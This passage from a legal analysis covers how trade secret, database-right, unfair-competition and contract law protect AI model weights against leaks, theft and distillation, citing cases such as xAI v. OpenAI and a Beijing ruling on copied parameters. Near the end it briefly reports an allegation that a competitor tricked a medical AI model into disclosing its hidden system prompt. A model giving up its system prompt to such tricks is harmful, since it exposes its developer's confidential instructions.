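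The Court of Appeal accepted that a secret may survive an internet posting if the posting is so obscure, brief or limited that competitors do not generally learn of it. Later courts have applied this idea. In *United States v. Genovese* (2005), the defendant had found leaked source code for Microsoft's Windows online and offered to sell copies from his website. He argued that code already on the internet could not be a trade secret. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charge, because an illicit release does not end protection unless the information becomes generally known or readily available by proper means. In *Syncsort v. Innovative Routines* (2011), a federal court in New Jersey found that a software company's command language was still secret even though its manual had appeared online.

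Under these cases, the first hours after model weights leak are very important. The size of the file gives the developer a little time, since 5.6 terabytes takes more than five days to download at 100 megabits per second. A developer that had the only leaked copy removed on the first day could plausibly argue that the secret had survived. If thousands of people finish downloading the file and start sharing it, *Bunner* is the closer precedent, and the developer will probably lose its trade secret.

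Courts are unlikely to accept that leaked weights stay secret however many copies exist, even though the argument fits the words of the statute. A developer could argue that nobody can "know" trillions of numbers, and that downloading a stolen file is not a proper means of obtaining it. The association in *Bunner* could have said much the same about its encryption keys, but the court looked at whether anyone interested could get them. The 2016 change to the federal definition also shifts the focus to competitors, who are the most likely to have downloaded the file.

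In the public leak, the company that builds a product on the model may therefore escape liability if it downloads the weights after they have ceased to be secret. A competitor that knowingly took them on the first day would still be liable for what it did while they were secret. The person who posted the file also remains liable, but the developer would have to find them to sue. Trade secret law does not help the developer in the licence-breach case, because that case involves no secret.

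EU law expressly allows a defendant to have an injunction lifted once the information is no longer secret, unless the defendant was directly or indirectly responsible for the loss of secrecy. A competitor barred from using a model's weights could therefore have the injunction lifted if an unrelated party leaked them, but not if it leaked them itself.

### Injunctions, seizure and damages

A US court can order a defendant to stop using or disclosing a trade secret and to protect it, for example by deleting copies. It can also act when misuse is only threatened. However, it may not stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation rather than on what the person knows. According to Beck Reed Riden, California also rejects the theory, accepted in some other states, that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably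 use the old employer's secrets. A developer has a much stronger case against an engineer who copied the weights than against one who only remembers how the company trained them.

The DTSA allows emergency seizure when a defendant would probably ignore or evade an ordinary order. A court can send federal officers to take a drive or computer without warning its owner, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The developer must show, among other things, that it faces immediate and irreparable harm, that it will probably prove misappropriation, and that the defendant has the secret and would hide or destroy it if warned. It must also deposit money to cover the damage from a wrongful seizure. The developer's staff may not take part in the seizure, the court keeps the seized device offline, and a hearing normally follows within seven days.

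Seizure would be useful against a departing employee who has the weights on a portable drive at home. It would do little about a copy in a cloud account or in another country, and if the employee has already made a second copy, seizing the first may only alert them that the developer is investigating.

The owner can claim its actual loss, plus any profit or saving the defendant made that the loss does not already include. Alternatively, the court can set a reasonable royalty. For stolen weights, the largest item would often be the training cost the defendant avoided. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an owner can recover such savings when it has lost little itself. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), the Seventh Circuit upheld a $140 million award based on development costs the defendant had avoided. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out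 about $285 million in avoided costs, because the secrets had kept their value for their owner and an injunction had stopped the defendant from using them further. A developer that stops a thief early might therefore recover much less in the Second Circuit than in the Seventh.

If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award legal fees and add exemplary damages of up to twice the basic award. For example, if a court valued a competitor's saving at $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, exemplary damages could add up to $156 million, for a total of $234 million before fees. An employer cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to tell about the whistleblower immunity.

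Juries have awarded even larger sums, but Gatto's examples show that such awards often shrink or disappear later. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian more than $2 billion against its rival Pegasystems. An appeals court reversed the verdict, and the case went back for a new trial. In a California case over low-carbon fuel, however, the jury awarded Propel Fuels $604.9 million against Phillips 66, and the judge added $195 million in exemplary damages.

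The European Union's directive is less threatening to defendants. Courts must award damages that reflect the harm, taking into account lost profits and the infringer's unfair gains, or may instead set a lump sum based on a licence fee. Member states do not have to provide punitive damages and may limit what employees owe their employers for unintentional misappropriation. They can give owners up to six years to sue, whereas a DTSA claim must start within three years of when the owner discovered the misappropriation or should have done so. The DTSA's starting point helps a developer whose weights a thief has been running secretly in a private data centre.

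### Criminal penalties

The chapter of US law that contains the DTSA also creates two federal crimes. Fines and damages may not deter an engineer who expects to earn millions from a competitor or a foreign government, but prison might. The table gives the maximum penalties from the text of the law in WIPO's database.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
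|---|---|---|
| Who must benefit | Someone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent of one |
| Individuals | 10 years in prison, a fine, or both | 15 years in prison, a fine of $5 million, or both |
| Organisations | A fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | A fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

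For individuals who steal trade secrets, the general limit on federal fines is $250,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime. For organisations, the value of the secret includes the research costs they avoided. With the GPT-4 figure, three times that value would again be $234 million.

Both offences cover people who copy, send or knowingly receive a secret, and both extend to attempts and conspiracies. Their intent requirements differ. For economic espionage, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The benefit does not have to be economic, so the offence could apply to weights that a state wants for its military. Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer Linwei Ding with both offences.

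The theft offence requires that a person intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. An engineer who sells the weights to a competitor clearly meets this test. Someone who posts them online for political reasons might not, although prosecutors could argue that the leaker intended other companies to profit.

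According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, prosecutors can often also charge defendants accused of stealing trade secrets with computer fraud, wire fraud or transporting stolen property. Both trade secret offences can also support charges of racketeering and money laundering. The EU directive contains no criminal offences and leaves criminal punishment to national law.

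### Theft abroad

US trade secret law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under US law. It also applies if someone committed an act in the United States in furtherance of the offence.

In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024), the Seventh Circuit applied the second rule to a civil suit. Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, had hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office who brought thousands of confidential files with them. Hytera used the secrets in radios that it sold worldwide and promoted at US trade shows. The court held that this promotion was enough of a connection to the United States for Motorola to claim Hytera's profits from foreign sales too. A foreign competitor that runs stolen weights abroad and markets the resulting service in the United States could face a similar claim.

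The law would almost certainly cover the foreign hackers in the test case, because they copied the file from a network in the United States. But this has limited practical use while their government protects them. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and with economic espionage, but none has stood trial.

A US developer has less legal protection if it keeps a copy of its weights abroad. If foreign hackers stole the file from a data centre in Europe and did nothing in the United States, the DTSA would not apply, because its test depends on who the offender is and where the acts took place, not on the victim's nationality. The developer would have to rely on the law of the country where the data centre was.

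### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, showed how hard it is to hold a competitor liable. xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain the company's secrets and had encouraged some of them to steal source code (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2025).

OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) describes xAI's most specific allegations, which concerned two engineers, and argues that they were insufficient. Xuechen Li allegedly uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account and then copied it to his laptop. Jimmy Fraiture allegedly downloaded source code and other confidential material, but xAI said in its own complaint that he deleted the code before he started at OpenAI. An OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to what xAI described as a cloud storage location.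 OpenAI replied that the link led to personnel paperwork, and xAI did not allege that Li uploaded any code there.

In an amended complaint, xAI listed its secrets more fully. According to Beck Reed Riden's summary, they included Grok's source code and architecture, methods for training, fine-tuning and safety tuning, computing cluster designs, techniques for building data centres, and business information such as product plans and supplier prices. xAI also alleged that a finance executive had taken a confidential plan for expanding its data centres. Grok's weights are not on the list, so the case concerned the knowledge needed to build a model rather than a finished model.

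Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". The engineers had dealt with the same recruiter over the encrypted app Signal and had allegedly downloaded files while negotiating their jobs. In her view, these facts did not support an inference that OpenAI had encouraged theft, and xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received the files.

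The next version of the complaint focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI wanted Grok 4's secrets because it lagged in some of the training techniques that Li understood. Judge Lin dismissed this complaint on 15 June 2026, without permission to file another. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that such a question does not amount to asking for secrets.

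The first slide of Li's presentation contained the words "confidential material". According to heise online's *AI secrets*, this did not help xAI because the label could have referred to internal information that was not a trade secret, or to Li's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. The complaint also did not allege that Li had used the slides in his application. The judge held that a company is not liable just for knowing about a theft, because it must acquire, use or disclose the secret. She refused xAI's request to return in six months with any evidence that emerged from its separate case against Li.

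The ruling did not decide whether Li stole anything. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case against the defendant. xAI sued Li a month before it sued OpenAI, and its *Complaint* (2025) against him alleges trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract, fraud and violation of California's computer access law. Li denies wrongdoing. He is also under federal criminal investigation, and FBI agents searched his home and seized his phones and computers the day before xAI sued him.

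xAI's early success against Li made its case against OpenAI harder. It obtained an emergency order that barred him from working at OpenAI until it had confirmed the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Since Li never started work, xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets there. A developer in the same position should probably still seek the order, because keeping its secrets away from a competitor is worth more than a better claim for damages.

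xAI also faced a problem of timing. An owner normally needs a competitor's internal records to prove what it did with stolen information, but it gets them only in discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence. To get that far, its complaint must already be plausible. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for outside signs such as patent filings or unusually fast progress. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a court accepted expert evidence that a new self-driving car company could not have developed its technology independently in ten weeks. Such evidence is harder to find in AI, where many companies release better models every few months.

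Stolen weights should be easier to trace than stolen code or training methods. A competitor that offered the stolen model as a service would reveal the theft, because the model's answers, and in some cases its word probabilities, would closely match the original's. In discovery, an expert could then compare the two sets of weights number by number. Light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their old values, while independently trained models don't have similar weights. A thief could make comparison harder by reordering the neurons, but an expert could look for the same values in a different order. A more careful thief would use the stolen model only in private, to produce training data for another model, whose weights need not resemble the original's.

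### Describing a secret without giving it away

A plaintiff must identify its trade secret precisely enough for the defendant to argue that the information was public or that the defendant's own staff developed it. A precise description also keeps the plaintiff from changing its claim to match whatever it later finds in the defendant's files. Beck Reed Riden cites law professor John Villasenor's warning that a company cannot claim whatever its AI system does as a secret without being able to explain it.

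In California's state courts, a trade secret owner who sues must describe the secret with reasonable particularity before beginning discovery about it. The Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025) that the DTSA has no such rule, so under federal law courts usually decide whether the description is specific enough after the parties have exchanged evidence.

Weights are easier to identify than most secrets. The owner can give the model's name, version, date and file size, along with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so if the defendant's file has the same hash, it is almost certainly an exact copy. Even a slightly fine-tuned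 copy would have a different hash, so the owner also needs a way for the court to compare the files themselves.

Under the DTSA, a court must let the owner of an alleged secret explain under seal (out of public view) why it should stay confidential before ordering its disclosure. US judges also commonly restrict the most sensitive evidence to outside lawyers and independent experts. An expert could compare the two sets of weights on a computer with no internet connection and report only how similar they were.

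Secrecy is harder to protect in criminal cases because defendants have a right to see the evidence against them. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), defendants accused of trying to steal a process for making an anti-cancer drug asked for the documents describing it. The Third Circuit held that the government did not have to prove that an actual trade secret existed, because it had charged them only with attempt and conspiracy. Prosecutors can sometimes keep the secret itself out of the trial by charging only these offenses.

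EU courts can also limit who sees documents and attends hearings, and can publish judgments with the secrets removed. But those with access must include at least one individual from each party, as well as the lawyers, so a developer suing a rival there must expect someone from the rival to see its evidence. That person may not use or disclose the information, even after the case ends, unless the court finds that it was never a trade secret or it later becomes generally known.

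## Database rights and unfair competition law

Copyright probably does not cover model weights because no person chose the numbers, and trade secret protection ends once enough people have them. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) lets someone who invests substantially in making a database stop others from copying it, without requiring authorship or secrecy. Lawyers call this the sui generis ("of its own kind") right because it is separate from copyright and patents.

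### What the right covers

The directive defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be accessed individually. The contents can be numbers and need not be original. The right does not cover programs used to make or run a database.

The maker of a database must show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. The maker is whoever took the initiative and the financial risk, which rules out subcontractors. A cloud company that ran a training job for a fee would therefore have no claim.

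The right covers extraction, which means transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, even temporarily. It also covers re-utilisation, which means making the contents available to the public. If weights qualified, a person who downloaded the file would extract its contents, and a company that loaded it onto a server would probably extract them again. Someone who posted the file online would re-utilise it. Selling access to the model is a harder case because customers receive only text.

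Infringement doesn't require a contract, and under the directive it doesn't depend on whether the copier knew of a theft. Others need the maker's permission to copy a substantial part even after the maker has opened the database to the public, according to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) on four 2004 rulings about sports data. These features would suit a developer whose weights had leaked.

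Protection lasts 15 years from the 1 January after the maker completes the database. If the database becomes public during that time, a new 15-year term starts on the following 1 January. A database that a company finished in June 2026 and kept private would be protected until the end of 2041, and publication in 2030 would extend protection to the end of 2045. A substantial change that amounts to a substantial new investment gives the resulting database its own term.

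Only EU makers qualify for the EU database right. An individual must be a national of a member state or live in the EU. A company must be formed under a member state's law and have its registered office, central administration or main place of business in the EU. If it has only its registered office there, its operations must have a genuine and continuing link with a member state's economy. France's Mistral AI could meet this test, but OpenAI and Moonshot AI could not claim the right for models they make in the United States and China. A European subsidiary would have a better claim if it started the project and bore the risk itself. The United Kingdom has had a separate right for UK makers since 2021, and the United States has no equivalent.

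### Are weights independent items?

A file of weights is a collection of numbers, each with a fixed place in a named table, so a program can retrieve, for example, the weight in row 40 and column 12 of a given layer. This seems to meet the test in *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), one of the ECJ's football rulings, which requires some means of retrieving each item, such as an index. The French law firm Dreyfus denies that a model consists of individually accessible data and calls it a dynamic configuration. But weights normally stay fixed while a model runs, and anyone with the file can look each one up.

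Dreyfus's description of a model as relational is more persuasive. Under *OPAP*, a database's items must be separable from one another without losing their value. The courier network passes this test, because a planner who saw only its weight for distance would learn that each kilometre adds about three minutes. In a model with trillions of weights, nobody could learn anything from a single value of 0.017, because its effect depends on the other weights.

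The best authority for developers is the CJEU's *Freistaat Bayern v Verlag Esterbauer* (2015). Bavaria published topographic maps at a scale of 1:50,000, and an Austrian publisher scanned them to extract routes for cyclists, mountain bikers and inline skaters. The publisher argued that a point on a map has almost no value outside it, since the code for "church" at a pair of coordinates does not reveal which town the church is in. The court replied that several pieces of information can together form one independent item, and that an item is still independent if it loses value on extraction but keeps some informative value. Its value to any interested third party counts, not just its value to a typical map user.

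The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* interprets this ruling to mean that weights can qualify if some people value them. But the ruling concerned the value of a piece taken out of the whole, such as Bavaria's cycle routes, which were useful without the rest of the map. The post confuses this with the value of the whole weights file.

Some parts of a model are also useful on their own. A language model starts with a table that gives each token a row of numbers. Related words tend to have similar rows, so a researcher can use the table by itself to compare words. Developers also move components, such as the part that processes images, from one model to another. Wolters Kluwer's *20 years after the birth of the Database Directive* criticises the court for apparently treating the independent commercial value of such reuse as enough. On that reading, these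 parts would pass, but most other weights would have a much weaker claim.

Drazdauskas accepts the developers' argument in full and finds that weights meet the tests of separability, individual access and autonomous value. A court could agree, given how broadly the Bavarian ruling defines a database, but it would have to explain what information a single weight conveys on its own. Developers would also need to keep their arguments consistent, because comparing weights to object code helps them under copyright law but makes the file look more like a program than a database.

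### Collecting data and creating it

Even if weights form a database, the developer must show the right kind of investment, and the case for protection is weakest on this point. The 2004 rulings concerned betting companies that had used, without a licence, the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues, which covered about 2,000 matches a season. The ECJ held that investment in obtaining contents means the resources used to find and collect existing materials, not those used to create them. The leagues had created the fixtures by deciding who would play whom and when. Listing the matches afterwards took no significant further effort.

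The British Horseracing Board lost to the bookmaker William Hill for a similar reason. It checked the identities of owners and jockeys before entering a horse in a race list, so the court treated the checks as part of creating the data.

Training creates weights in much the same way. The courier firm could not have found the value 2.12 anywhere before its program calculated it. Verification means checking that collected information is accurate, so testing the finished model is unlikely to count. A test shows whether the model answers well, but there is no separate fact to check a stored weight against. Presentation means arranging the items and making them individually accessible. For weights, this amounts to saving the file in a standard format, which costs very little.

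Wolters Kluwer replies that numbers exist already, so training only collects them. By that reasoning the football leagues should have won their cases, because dates and team names also existed before any fixture list. The post also makes a better argument, that weights represent information already in the training data. Training might record patterns that exist in text, much as a weather station records the existing temperature. But two good thermometers in the same place give nearly the same reading, while retraining on the same data can produce very different weights, so the particular numbers did not exist beforehand, even though the patterns may have.

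The post also draws on the legal scholar Matthias Leistner's suggestion that expensive structuring of raw data might count as investment in presentation. Training would then be a way of structuring the dataset. But presentation must make the contents of the database accessible, and the argument works only if it switches from treating the training documents as the contents to treating the weights as the contents. The weights do not present the training documents, because nobody can look up a given document in a model. If the weights are themselves the contents, training produced them and did not merely arrange them.

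### A laboratory that spends 105 million euros

Suppose a laboratory in Lyon spends €5 million finding, collecting and checking existing documents, and €100 million training a model on them. The collection of documents and the file of weights could each be a database.

| Spending | Towards the training dataset | Towards the weights |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million on collecting and checking documents | Probably counts, as obtaining and verification | Does not count, because the file does not contain the documents as items |
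| €100 million on training | Does not count, because the dataset was already complete | Probably does not count, because it paid for creating the numbers; might count as presentation if a court accepted Wolters Kluwer's argument |
| The small cost of saving and indexing the weights | Does not count | Might count as presentation, but is unlikely to be substantial |

The laboratory probably has a right in its dataset, but less than 5% of its spending counts towards it. If it had paid people to write new examples, that spending would not count either, because it would have gone on creating data. A thief who copied the documents would infringe the right, but one who copied only the weights probably would not. This is a strange result for a right that protects investment. The court explained that the directive aims to encourage systems for storing and processing existing information.

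The laboratory could argue that its weights contain a substantial part of the documents, since extraction covers a transfer in any form. A few memorised passages would hardly be enough. As in copyright, the argument would also be tactically risky, because websites the laboratory had scraped could use it against the laboratory.

### Harm to the investment

A database owner must also show that the copying threatens its investment. In the CJEU's *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), Melons' search engine copied and indexed job advertisements from CV-Online's website and other sites. The court held that Melons was extracting and re-utilising the database, but that CV-Online could prohibit this only if it created a risk that CV-Online would not recoup its investment through the database's normal operation. National courts must weigh that risk against the interest of users and competitors in getting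 information and building new products from it. Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns* describes the ruling as a change of tone after years in which the court interpreted the right broadly.

If weights qualified, a developer would have its strongest case against a company that sold access to a stolen model, because that company would take its customers. A hobbyist who ran a leaked copy at home, or a researcher who studied one, would do little measurable harm. The developer would struggle to show harm from copies of a model it had already withdrawn from sale. The investment at risk must also be of the kind the directive protects. If training costs do not count, the Lyon laboratory cannot sue a copier for preventing it from recovering its €100 million.

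### China's ruling on copied parameters

The directive leaves unfair competition law in place. That law governs how businesses behave, so it can apply even when nobody owns a right in what a competitor copied. The clearest example involving model weights comes from China.

Douyin, the company behind the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched a video effect on 15 June 2020 that turned users into cartoon characters in real time. Fifty days later, Yiruike launched a similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, claiming that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of its model. A Beijing district court found unfair competition, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the protection came from Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition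 Law, a general clause on fair business conduct, not from copyright.

According to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing party committee's legal affairs office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), technical experts compared the two models. The models' cartoons shared a style, small details and visual flaws. The models also matched closely in their structure, resolution, activation functions and the data in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images. Yiruike said another company had developed its model independently, but Yiruike could not produce adequate records of the design, training data or tuning. The court inferred copying from the close match, Yiruike's opportunity to access the other model and the missing records.

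According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the appeal court found that Douyin had a legally protected interest in its model because it had invested heavily in it, including in hand-drawn training images and computing power, and the model had brought it revenue and a competitive advantage. The court also found that Yiruike had avoided the time and cost of training, contrary to accepted business ethics in AI, and had offered a close substitute to similar users. Spending on creating data was a main reason for protection in this case, although it does not count towards the EU database right.

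Yiruike had to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. The total, about $220,000, was less than a third of what Douyin had claimed. The court dismissed Douyin's other requests, including one for an order to stop the infringement. An award of that size would hardly deter a competitor from taking a large language model, although a developer with greater losses could claim more.

In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of typical cases, which it publishes to make judgments more consistent. These cases do not bind later courts as common-law precedents do. Nevertheless, *The Evolving China’s Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* (Xu, 2025) credits the ruling with establishing that the law can protect model structures and parameters.

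### Publication and proof in China

Chinese unfair competition law can still protect a data owner after the data has become public. 吴 and 郑 (2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, discuss a company that had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech for training AI. A competitor offered 200 hours of the recordings as a free download to attract users to its own website. The trial court treated the recordings as a trade secret. The appeal court disagreed because the owner had already published a download link for those 200 hours. It still found unfair competition, because the competitor had ignored the terms of the open licence, diverted users and deprived the owner of the chance to receive suggestions for improving the data. The competitor had to pay 100,000 yuan in damages and 2,300 yuan in costs.

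By the same reasoning, a developer might have a claim in China against a company that built a competing product on leaked weights, even if the weights had already been downloaded thousands of times. However, that company would not have broken a licence, so the developer would need another reason to call its conduct dishonest. 吴 and 郑 warn that such claims are often harder to prove than trade secret claims.

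Chinese courts can also make copying easier to prove. In a trade secret case that the Supreme People's Court decided in December 2025, a company had spent 17 months developing software that recognised which word a child was pointing at. Former staff founded their own company and launched a similar product less than two months later. At their old employer, they had access to the training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images. The court required them to show where their technology came from, and they lost because they could not. By contrast, xAI's US complaint against OpenAI failed before discovery.

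A general clause on business ethics gives courts a lot of discretion, which makes outcomes hard to predict. The Beijing casebook warns against treating unfair competition law as a solution for every new technology. It advises courts to accept similarities that result from public research or lawful improvement, so that companies can build on one another's work. The clause also targets business competitors, so it would suit a claim against the company that hired the departing employee, but not one against a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service.

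### Unfair competition law elsewhere

Unfair competition law between businesses varies across Europe. French courts can award damages for parasitism, in which one business profits from another's investment without paying for it. This could help the Lyon laboratory recover some of its training costs. English law has no general claim for unfair competition.

The closest US equivalent is the misappropriation claim that the Supreme Court recognised in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), after one news agency copied another's reports. Section 301 of the Copyright Act has displaced most claims of this kind. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the Second Circuit preserved a narrow version for time-sensitive information, when a direct competitor's copying threatens the owner's incentive to gather it. Model weights fit this version poorly because they keep their value for months rather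 than hours.

### Japan's protection for shared data

Japan has a more specific rule for data that is neither secret nor freely available. A 2018 amendment to its Unfair Competition Prevention Act, in effect since July 2019, protects data that a business shares with selected recipients, such as maps or machine readings that several companies use. The rule covers technical or business information that a business has accumulated in significant quantity, supplies to specific people and controls electronically, for example with passwords. It excludes trade secrets, which have their own rules.

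Weights could meet these conditions if a developer supplied them to paying customers through password-protected accounts. The rule would be most useful if the developer had so many customers that a court doubted whether the weights were still secret. It would give no extra protection to a developer that offers only a chat service, because that developer does not supply the weights to anyone. Japanese courts do not appear to have applied the rule to weights.

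The act prohibits obtaining shared data by theft, fraud or other wrongful means, and using or disclosing data obtained in this way. A customer who received the data properly can be liable for misusing it in breach of a duty to the supplier, if the customer acted for wrongful gain or to cause harm. Later holders are liable only if they actually know of the wrongdoing, whereas under Japanese trade secret law gross negligence can be enough. A company that bought the data innocently and learned of the wrongdoing later can continue using it, but its right to pass it on is limited. The supplier can seek an injunction and damages, but there are no criminal penalties.

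The protection does not apply to data identical to information that the public can already use free of charge. A developer that publishes its weights for free therefore loses the protection. A public leak probably has the same effect, because the exception as worded does not depend on who released the information.

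## Distillation: imitating a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire much of a closed-weight model's ability without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. This is called distillation, and engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Henderson and Lemley describe it as a common way to make a small, cheap model that performs almost as well as a large one. A company that distils its own model has no legal problem, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

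### How the student learns

Suppose one of the questions is a physics problem, and the teacher returns a page of working. The student predicts that page one token at a time. When it gives a low probability to the token the teacher wrote, the training program adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. After training on many such pages, the student works through new problems in a way similar to the teacher's.

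In March 2023, Stanford researchers used this method to build a model called Alpaca. They collected 52,000 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on them, shortly after LLaMA's weights had leaked. An Ars Technica article quoted in *Phrase Of The Week* gives the total cost as about $600. The cost was low partly because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and the researchers only needed OpenAI's answers to train it to respond like an assistant. A company trying to match a leading model needs a strong starting model of its own, many more answers and much more computing power.

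In the courier example, anyone who knew the formula could work out the weights from the answers. If the network predicts 20 minutes for 4 kilometres with 2 stops, and 19 minutes for 5 kilometres with 1 stop, only the weights 3 and 4 fit both answers. A large language model is far too complicated for this to work on the whole file, but researchers have recovered the exact values of certain layers of a closed-weight model from its outputs. Henderson and Lemley consider this closer to traditional reverse engineering. Distillation copies no weights, and the student ends up with different numbers and often a different architecture.

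An expert who compared the two models' weights would find no match, so the developer loses the best evidence it would have against someone who stole the weights. It would have to rely on its records of who asked what and on similarities between the models' answers. Similar answers are weaker evidence than matching weights because many models learn from the same public text, including text generated by other models.

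### Reverse engineering and trade secrets

The DTSA, the main US trade secret law, excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. This exception keeps trade secrets weaker than patents. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains that a patent is hard to obtain and lasts only 20 years, but gives its owner a monopoly. A trade secret is easy to create, but anyone may work it out from a product or develop it independently.

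Lawyers did not always expect this exception to matter for AI. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Hrdy (2025) recalls asking a panel at a 2023 trade secret conference whether ChatGPT could be reverse engineered, which made several panellists laugh. Hrdy now thinks it can be, at least partly.

Before a court considers the exception, the developer has to identify a secret that the distiller took. The model's answers are a poor candidate, and *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a commentary on European law, calls it a stretch to treat them as secret when thousands of users can obtain them. The weights are secret, but the student model does not contain them.

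Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* discusses a theory that avoids this difficulty. Under this theory, the secret is everything the model learned in training, which the owner makes available only through controlled access. Distillation then resembles extracting something the owner chose not to release more than taking apart a purchased product. But manufacturers also prefer to keep the workings of their machines secret, and buyers are still allowed to study them. The student model also learns only to give similar answers, not to reproduce the teacher's internal workings. If a court protected the ability to give such answers, the developer would have something close to a patent, but without an examination or an expiry date.

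The developer's best precedent may be *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy reads the software cases as treating scraping as improper means, especially when the terms of use prohibit it, and concludes that distillation could lead to liability. However, Compulife's quotes came from a secret database, so a large enough collection reproduced part of it, whereas a collection of a model's answers does not reproduce any part of the weights file.

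*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal newsletter, argues that users lose the reverse-engineering defence if they knowingly break an anti-distillation term they accepted. It relies partly on *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), in which the Federal Circuit enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. But the court was ruling on a contract claim, and its decision does not make every breach of contract trade secret theft. The DTSA's list of improper means includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but a promise not to build a competitor is a different kind of duty, particularly if the user is free to publish the answers. Henderson and Lemley add that courts disagree about whether bans on reverse engineering are enforceable, and they oppose letting standard terms override a limit on trade secret law.

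The newsletter's argument about access is stronger. It treats bypassing a provider's access controls as improper means, and the DTSA's definition of that term includes misrepresentation. A company that lied to get an account would struggle to present its conduct as ordinary study of a public product. The developer would still have to show that the company acquired a trade secret.

A secret is easier to identify when the model reveals a specific text. The medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Pathway, of tricking its model into disclosing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. Rutledge (2025) reports that OpenEvidence calls these instructions its "crown jewels". Pathway could reply that it only reverse engineered a product that anyone could query. A developer would have a much weaker claim that ordinary answers to physics problems are secret,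 because it intends its customers to read them.

EU law lets contracts restrict reverse engineering, so a valid contract term against distillation could matter more in a European trade secret case than in an American one. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* says there is no obvious reason to treat prompting a public AI service differently from studying other products.

### Who owns the answers

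Copyright is even less useful to the developer. A model's answers probably have no copyright in the United States, because no human wrote them. If a user's prompt is creative enough for copyright, the user owns that copyright. Under the UK rule on computer-generated works, the distiller would probably be the author, because they typed the prompts.

Developers have also given users whatever rights they might have in a model's output. Henderson and Lemley surveyed terms from 2023 and 2024 and found that OpenAI assigned any such rights to the user. Anthropic did the same for users who complied with its terms. A distiller who broke those terms might not receive the assignment, but Anthropic probably had no rights in the output to assign.

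Even if a court recognised copyright in the weights, the distiller would not have copied them. Many developers would also have to argue against their own claim that fair use allows them to train on other people's books and websites, because a competitor could make the same claim about training on their models' answers.

### Promises not to build a competitor

Contract gives developers a more direct claim. OpenAI's 2023 terms barred users from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Henderson and Lemley found comparable restrictions in the terms of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Some open-weight licences also had them. Meta banned the use of Llama's outputs to improve other language models until it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, when it instead required developers of derivative models to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

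Most US courts will hold users to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice. A company that agreed to the terms when it opened an account would struggle to deny that it accepted them. Terms are harder to enforce when a service is open to anyone without an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public data from Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

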